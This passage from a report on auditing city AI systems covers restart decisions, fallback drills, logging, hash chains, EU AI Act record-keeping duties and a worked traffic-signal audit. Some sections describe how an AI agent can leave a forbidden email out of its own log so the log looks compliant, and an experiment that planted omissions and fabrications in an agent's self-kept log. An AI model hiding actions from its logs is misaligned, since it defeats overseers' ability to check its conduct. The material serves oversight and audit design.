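With $p = 10\%$, $d = 80\%$, $F = 500$ and $c = 5$, the test is worth up to about nine weeks of delay. If the system passes, the chance of a remaining fault falls to about 2%. A second test that would catch 80% of the faults the first missed is then worth less than two weeks, and a third is worth only two or three days. Repeating the same test is worth even less, because it will probably miss the same faults.

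A limited restart reduces $F$. If the system restarts in one district out of ten, the loss from a remaining fault might fall from 500 to 50, and the first test would justify less than a week's delay. The city also regains some of the system's benefits and collects evidence that laboratory tests could not provide. A limited restart works for traffic signals, because staff can quickly restore the old timings, but it is much less suitable for a child-welfare score, because even a small trial could do permanent harm.

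A long stop can make restarting more dangerous. Metro had to train its drivers in a mode that many had presumably never used in service, and some then pressed the wrong button. A system that learns from past data may also be out of date by the time it restarts.

An independent decision-maker reduces the temptation to restart early, but may be too cautious because delay mostly hurts others. After the Green and Yellow lines got their approval, the Greater Washington Board of Trade complained of years of delay in its *Letter to WMATA and WMSC Boards Urging Dispute Resolution Process* and asked for a formal way to resolve such disputes. To limit delay, an order to keep a system off should expire on a set date, when the decision-maker should have to approve a limited return or state publicly what evidence is still missing. The system should stay off until the decision-maker approves its return,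 so that an operator can't get it back simply by waiting.

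## How to audit downgrades, switches and human fallback

Whoever decides whether a stopped system can go back into service needs records of what it did. A city also needs to know before an emergency whether its fallback works. That takes three separate audits, because a good design can deteriorate in use, and staff who pass every drill can still mishandle a real failure.

| Audit | Evidence | Auditor | What counts as failure |
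|---|---|---|---|
| Design, before use | Safe states and their time limits, triggers, shared dependencies, test results | An engineer who works for neither the vendor nor the department buying the system | A switch nobody has tested, or an action nobody has the authority to take |
| Readiness, during use | Drill results, staff rotas, training records, contracts | The city's internal auditor, with outside technical help | Help that arrives after the safe state has run out |
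| Conduct, after an incident | Logs, phone records, interviews | An investigator independent of the operator | A required step that came late or never, or no record either way |

In a design audit, the auditor can list every action in the plan and identify who carries it out and how they learn that it worked. Carlucci and colleagues took a similar approach to AI developers' published safety frameworks. They found four control actions with no named executor, including the authority to pause or restrict a system. One named controller could temporarily expand a deployment, but none had the matching authority to shrink it. Someone inside a company may hold these powers even if the public documents don't mention it, so the paper treats such gaps as reasons to ask for evidence. Two analysts could produce different lists from the same plan, so a city might have two people work separately and then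 compare their lists.

A readiness audit checks that the fallback still has competent staff and is still exercised. UK financial firms have a comparable duty. According to Shelby, they must set an impact tolerance, which is the greatest disruption a service can bear, and show they would stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. For example, a city could set a limit of 30 minutes for traffic signals flashing red on a busy road, and it would fail the audit if police took longer than that to arrive in a drill.

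In a conduct audit, the investigator compares what people and equipment did with what the plan required. The outcome is a poor guide to whether they met those requirements, because negligence can leave a traffic signal dark for an hour without causing a crash.

### Claims that an auditor can check

An auditor can't check the claim "our signals fail safely", because it doesn't specify which signals, which failures or how safe. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, lists four things to settle before anyone reaches a verdict:

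- the policy and its version
- the actions and period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

Zhao invents a firm that says a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. For one email, the agent's log records an employee clicking "confirm" in a chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, that one email contradicts the claim. Supporting the claim would take evidence about every email in the period. If the server's log is missing, the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

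Zhao also proves that an operator's own log can never be enough to support such a claim. If an agent sends one forbidden email and leaves it out of its log, the log can look the same as if the agent had followed the policy all month. An auditor who reads only that log can't tell which happened. The proof assumes that independent records are always accurate, which real ones aren't, and Zhao has not tested the method in practice.

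Without the "undecidable" verdict, auditors might count a lost log as a pass. A vendor whose records disappear should not get a better result than one whose records show a failure. A contract could let the city withhold payment in both cases, although a missing log doesn't prove that anyone was harmed.

### What to log

Auditors need a record of the system's operation to confirm that its fallback worked, because a settings file can show only that the fallback exists. The log of each downgrade should include the following.

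| What to record | Why | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor readings and thresholds, including the minutes beforehand | Shows whether the trigger should have acted sooner | The monitor |
| Versions of the model, software and settings | Links a failure to an update | The server |
| Mode before, mode ordered and mode confirmed | Reveals an order that never took effect | The equipment on the street |
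| The person or program that ordered the change | Shows whether it had the authority | The login system |
| Times of the failure, detection, order, safe state and human response | Shows where the delay was | Several records with synchronised clocks |
| Staff on duty and cases waiting | Shows whether people could cope | The phone or rota system |
| People affected, including protected groups | Shows who bore the harm | Sensors, complaints and visits |
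| The restart decision, its evidence and who made it | Allows someone to review it | The decision-maker |

The best official advice on this for physical systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published with security agencies from seven countries. It recommends logging an AI system under its own identity, separate from ordinary machine and user accounts. An investigator can then tell whether the AI or an engineer changed a signal's timing.

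The log has to contain the system's outputs as well as its inputs. Shelby notes that some AI systems give different outputs for identical inputs, so running the system again may not reproduce the failure.

Storage space is rarely a good reason to log less. If a controller makes a decision every ten seconds at each of 200 intersections, and each record takes one kilobyte, a year's log takes about 630 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Privacy is a better reason to log less when the system scores people. Zhao recommends that a second, independent record contain only the fields the auditor needs.

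### When the vendor controls the log

Many secure logs use a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. Each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so altering an old entry breaks the chain of matching hashes from that point on.

A hash chain catches an outsider who edits one entry, but a vendor with full control can rewrite the later entries and recalculate every hash. *BioFirewall* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its design for screening AI-generated genome designs. Someone could also delete the latest entries, because the remaining ones still form a valid chain. The remedy is for a second party to hold the latest hash and the number of entries. If the vendor sends these to the city every minute, it can secretly rewrite only the last minute of entries, but if it sends them once a day, it could rewrite most of an afternoon's incident.

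A city can audit downgrades, switches and human fallback without a blockchain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes one, but says a trusted timestamping service or a public append-only log could do the same job. A server run by the city's auditor might be enough.

None of these methods can reveal an event that the vendor never recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its design goals. In an experiment that Zhao cites, researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an AI agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28.

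The city therefore needs another record that the vendor doesn't write, such as lamp voltages from a signal cabinet or call times from the phone company. The auditor should check this record against the vendor's log, looking for street events missing from the log and log entries that match no street event. The city also needs its own copy of the vendor's log and the keys to decrypt it. In San Diego, only the vendor could decrypt the streetlight cameras' recordings.

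The contract should list what the vendor must preserve after a stop, because the law is unlikely to. *The Law of Stop* surveys 40 laws, standards and policies and finds that none fully specifies what must be preserved.

### Measuring speed and accuracy

Let $t_f$ be the time the failure began, $t_d$ the time of detection, $t_s$ the time the system reached its safe state and $t_h$ the time a person began to deal with it. Then

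$$\text{time to detect} = t_d - t_f, \qquad \text{time to safe state} = t_s - t_f, \qquad \text{time to human response} = t_h - t_d$$

A vendor may prefer to time a downgrade from when the system orders it, which hides any delay in detecting the fault. Averages can also mislead. If nine downgrades take five seconds and one takes 20 minutes, the average is about two minutes. The city should ask for the median and the worst case.

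Needless triggers are fairly easy to count because each one leaves a log entry that staff can investigate, but missed triggers leave none, so the auditor needs a second way of finding faults. Suppose a monitor finds 40 faults in a year, technicians' inspections find 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The monitor caught 24 of the technicians' 30, or 80%. If it caught the same share of all faults, there were about 50, so it missed about ten. The technicians found six of those, which leaves about four that nobody found. This estimate assumes that the two methods miss faults independently. If both tend to miss the same subtle faults, the true total is higher.

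An operator should often downgrade on weak evidence, so a high rate of needless triggers isn't a failure in itself. The auditor should compare the share of alarms that turn out to be real with the threshold the city chose. If the city decided to act on a 2% chance of a fault but only one alarm in 200 (0.5%) is real, the trigger is too sensitive.

### Drills and fault injection

Fault injection means introducing a fault on purpose to see what happens. Staff might disconnect a server, replay old sensor data or revoke an AI agent's credentials. They can also test for silent failures. For example, a child-welfare office could add invented referrals with deliberately wrong scores and count how many the screeners correct, as long as no real family is involved.

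CISA recommends testing first on test equipment, then on realistic systems with physical hardware attached, and only then on live systems. For traffic signals, the city could first test a spare cabinet in a workshop, then one quiet intersection at 3 a.m. with a police officer present, and eventually a whole district. It should also rehearse a failure of many units at once, like the one in the San Francisco blackout.

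Announced drills are good for teaching the procedure and testing the equipment but poor for measuring human response, because an engineer who expects a call at ten will be sitting by the phone. An unannounced drill tests whether anyone notices the fault and whether the person on duty answers. It should surprise the vendor too, or the vendor may put its best team on shift. A safety officer still has to know about the drill and be able to cancel it, and emergency services need to know which alarms are part of the exercise.

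A tabletop exercise, in which people talk through a scenario, is cheaper and safer than a live test. It can reveal that two departments each expect the other to order a stop, but it can't detect equipment faults such as a rusted relay.

### What a run of successful drills can prove

The reasoning about a clean record in shadow mode also applies to drills, but the shortcut of $3/n$ is too rough when there are only a few. After $n$ independent drills without a failure, the exact upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is

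$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Drills without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A city that drills once a month and never sees a failure could therefore have a fallback that fails more than one time in five. It would need 59 successful drills in a row, or almost five years of monthly drills, to bring that possible failure rate just below 5%. If one of the drills failed, it would need 93 drills in total.

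Even 59 successful drills are weaker evidence than the formula suggests if they all took place under similar conditions. Suppose 30% of real faults happen at night, and the fallback always works by day but fails half the time at night, so its overall failure rate is 15%. A city that ran all 59 drills on weekday mornings would see no failures and conclude that the rate was below 5%.

Repeating a drill under the same conditions has a similar problem. Suppose a city runs 60 drills, testing five intersections on each of 12 evenings. If each evening's crew gets either all five right or all five wrong, the city has only 12 independent results, and the failure rate could still be 22%. The auditor should pick the date, hour, place and fault at random, and include shift changes and bad weather.

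Five years is also long enough for the model, the vendor and most of the staff to change, in which case the early drills reveal little about the current system. A city can partly avoid this problem by testing the parts separately. Technicians can check the flashing relay in 59 cabinets in a few weeks, and a supervisor can phone the duty engineer at a random time each week. Full drills are still needed to test whether the parts work together. A city should present a year of them as a search for weaknesses, not as proof of reliability.

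### The Deliberative Audit Method

Mushkani's Deliberative Audit Method covers a system's design, its use and its incidents, and involves community organisations as well as engineers. It works like this:

1. The participants agree on roles, protected services and fallbacks, and document the model and its data.
2. They use past logs and maps to work out whom different failures would affect.
3. The system runs in shadow mode, which tests the monitors, dashboards and notifications.
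4. Operators and community organisations challenge the assumptions in tabletop exercises and settle the rules for escalation.
5. The municipality decides whether to proceed and publishes its reasons, thresholds and fallbacks.
6. During operation, the public can see the monitors' results in near real time. Staff and the civic board hold regular drills and reviews, and each incident leads to a blameless review and a public report.

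The method comes with two worksheets. The pre-deployment worksheet covers the system's scope, operator and vendor, the services it must protect, and the reason and legal basis for each threshold. It also records the results of the fallback and shadow-mode tests, who attended the tabletop exercise, and what they disagreed about. Disagreements are worth recording because an investigator can later see whether someone predicted the failure.

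The post-incident worksheet records which monitor crossed its threshold, which override level and fallback followed, how long they lasted and whom the incident affected. It divides causes into technical, organisational and data problems, then tracks each correction until it is complete. It also records the dates, languages and contacts for the public notice.

This second worksheet starts with a monitor crossing its threshold, so it has no obvious place to record a failure that every monitor missed. A city should add lines for how people first learned of the problem and for the times needed to calculate the measures above. The method also lets the city approve its own system, so the city would have to bring in an independent auditor.

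The partners Mushkani consulted about fallbacks also worked through scenarios with synthetic maps and data, rehearsed escalation and reviewed the worksheets for clarity. The paper reports no field trial, so nobody yet knows whether the method helps cities find more faults or handle incidents better.

### Legal duties that create evidence

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by providers after sale and by deployers, such as cities, under Article 26. But the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. Detailed standards may eventually help. Zhao reports that in September 2026 an international standard on AI logging was in final draft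 and a European one was awaiting approval.

The logging duty starts in December 2027 or August 2028, on the same postponed timetable as the Act's other high-risk rules, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The compliance-software company Modulos says older systems are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

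Article 19 requires the logs to be kept for at least six months, according to Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, a software guide. Six months would be too short for a fault like the one in OXREC, which inspectors established seven years after it began. A city should require logs of decisions about people to be kept for at least as long as those people can appeal, and preferably longer.

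The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a likely link to the AI system, and within 15 days at most. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The reporting period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a city's record of when its staff first knew may determine whether a report was late.

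While investigating, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. A city should therefore restrict or disconnect a dangerous system at once, but have the provider copy the faulty version before repairing it.

Many failures would never reach a regulator this way. A signal that strands pedestrians for an hour without injuring anyone probably isn't a serious incident. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance would limit AI Act reports to fundamental-rights violations for infrastructure operators that already report under the EU's NIS-2 cybersecurity directive. They would report other incidents under their sector's own rules.

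In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving, within five calendar days if the crash meets certain criteria and monthly otherwise. The order covers only crashes, so a company need not report a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching it. The reports can also be wrong. NHTSA found that companies had reported some driver-assistance systems as automated driving, and vice versa.

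The guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary but covers more of what a readiness audit needs. It recommends an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them, timestamped logs of inputs and outputs, and thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. Operators should also be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control, and their incident plans should explain how to bypass the AI. A city can copy these points into a contract, but it has to choose the thresholds itself.

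### A stuck detector at one intersection

In the hypothetical city, the vendor of the learned signal controller claims that during May, whenever a side street at any of the 200 intersections has been red for three minutes, the cabinet will switch to its stored plan within ten seconds, and an engineer will open the alert within 15 minutes of receiving it. An auditor can check this claim. The vendor writes the server log, but the city keeps its own phone records and owns a recorder in each cabinet that measures lamp voltages.

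On 12 May, a detector at intersection 114 sticks and reports an empty side street. After synchronising the clocks, the auditor assembles this timeline.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 16:10:00 | Side street turns red | Cabinet recorder |
| 16:13:00 | Red reaches the three-minute limit | Cabinet recorder |
| 16:17:20 | A waiting driver phones the city | Phone records |
| 16:21:00 | Server detects a fault, alerts staff and orders the stored plan | Vendor's log |
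| 16:21:04 | Server lists the stored plan as active | Vendor's log |
| 16:22:30 | Cabinet switches to the stored plan | Cabinet recorder |
| 16:23:10 | Side street turns green | Cabinet recorder |
| 16:34:00 | Engineer opens the alert | Control-room login |

The vendor's log records a downgrade that took four seconds. The cabinet recorder shows that it took 90 seconds from the order and nine and a half minutes from the three-minute limit, including eight minutes for detection. This event therefore contradicts the vendor's claim. The engineer opened the alert after 13 minutes, which met the target, but the driver had phoned almost four minutes before the alert and nobody passed the message on.

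The auditor's most useful finding is that the trigger used the same detector as the learned controller. The trigger started counting only when the detector reported a waiting car, so the stuck detector disabled the trigger too. The auditor doesn't have to explain why the controller kept the side street red. The vendor's log was wrong because the server recorded the mode it had ordered without waiting for the cabinet to confirm it.

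The city had run 12 successful drills in the previous year, but all of them involved disconnecting the server. The drills provided some evidence about how the system handled lost connections, but they didn't test how it handled stuck detectors.

The auditor then searches the cabinet recorders for the rest of May and finds nine reds that lasted more than three minutes. The vendor's log shows a downgrade for six of them, so the trigger missed three. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. The log also shows eight needless downgrades, which is tolerable because the stored plan does little harm. One recorder was broken for four days, so the auditor cannot judge whether the trigger worked at that intersection on those days.

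The detector that should have counted the drivers waiting at intersection 114 failed, so the exact number is unknown and the auditor estimates it from the next intersection. The auditor also visits the crossing, where pedestrians could cross the main road only while the side street was green. Some would have had to wait 13 minutes or cross against the signal.

The auditor requires the trigger to use lamp voltages instead of the detector, the server to log the mode each cabinet confirms, and phone staff to be able to alert the control room directly. The finding stays open until the auditor has jammed detectors without warning at several randomly chosen intersections and each cabinet has switched to its stored plan in time.
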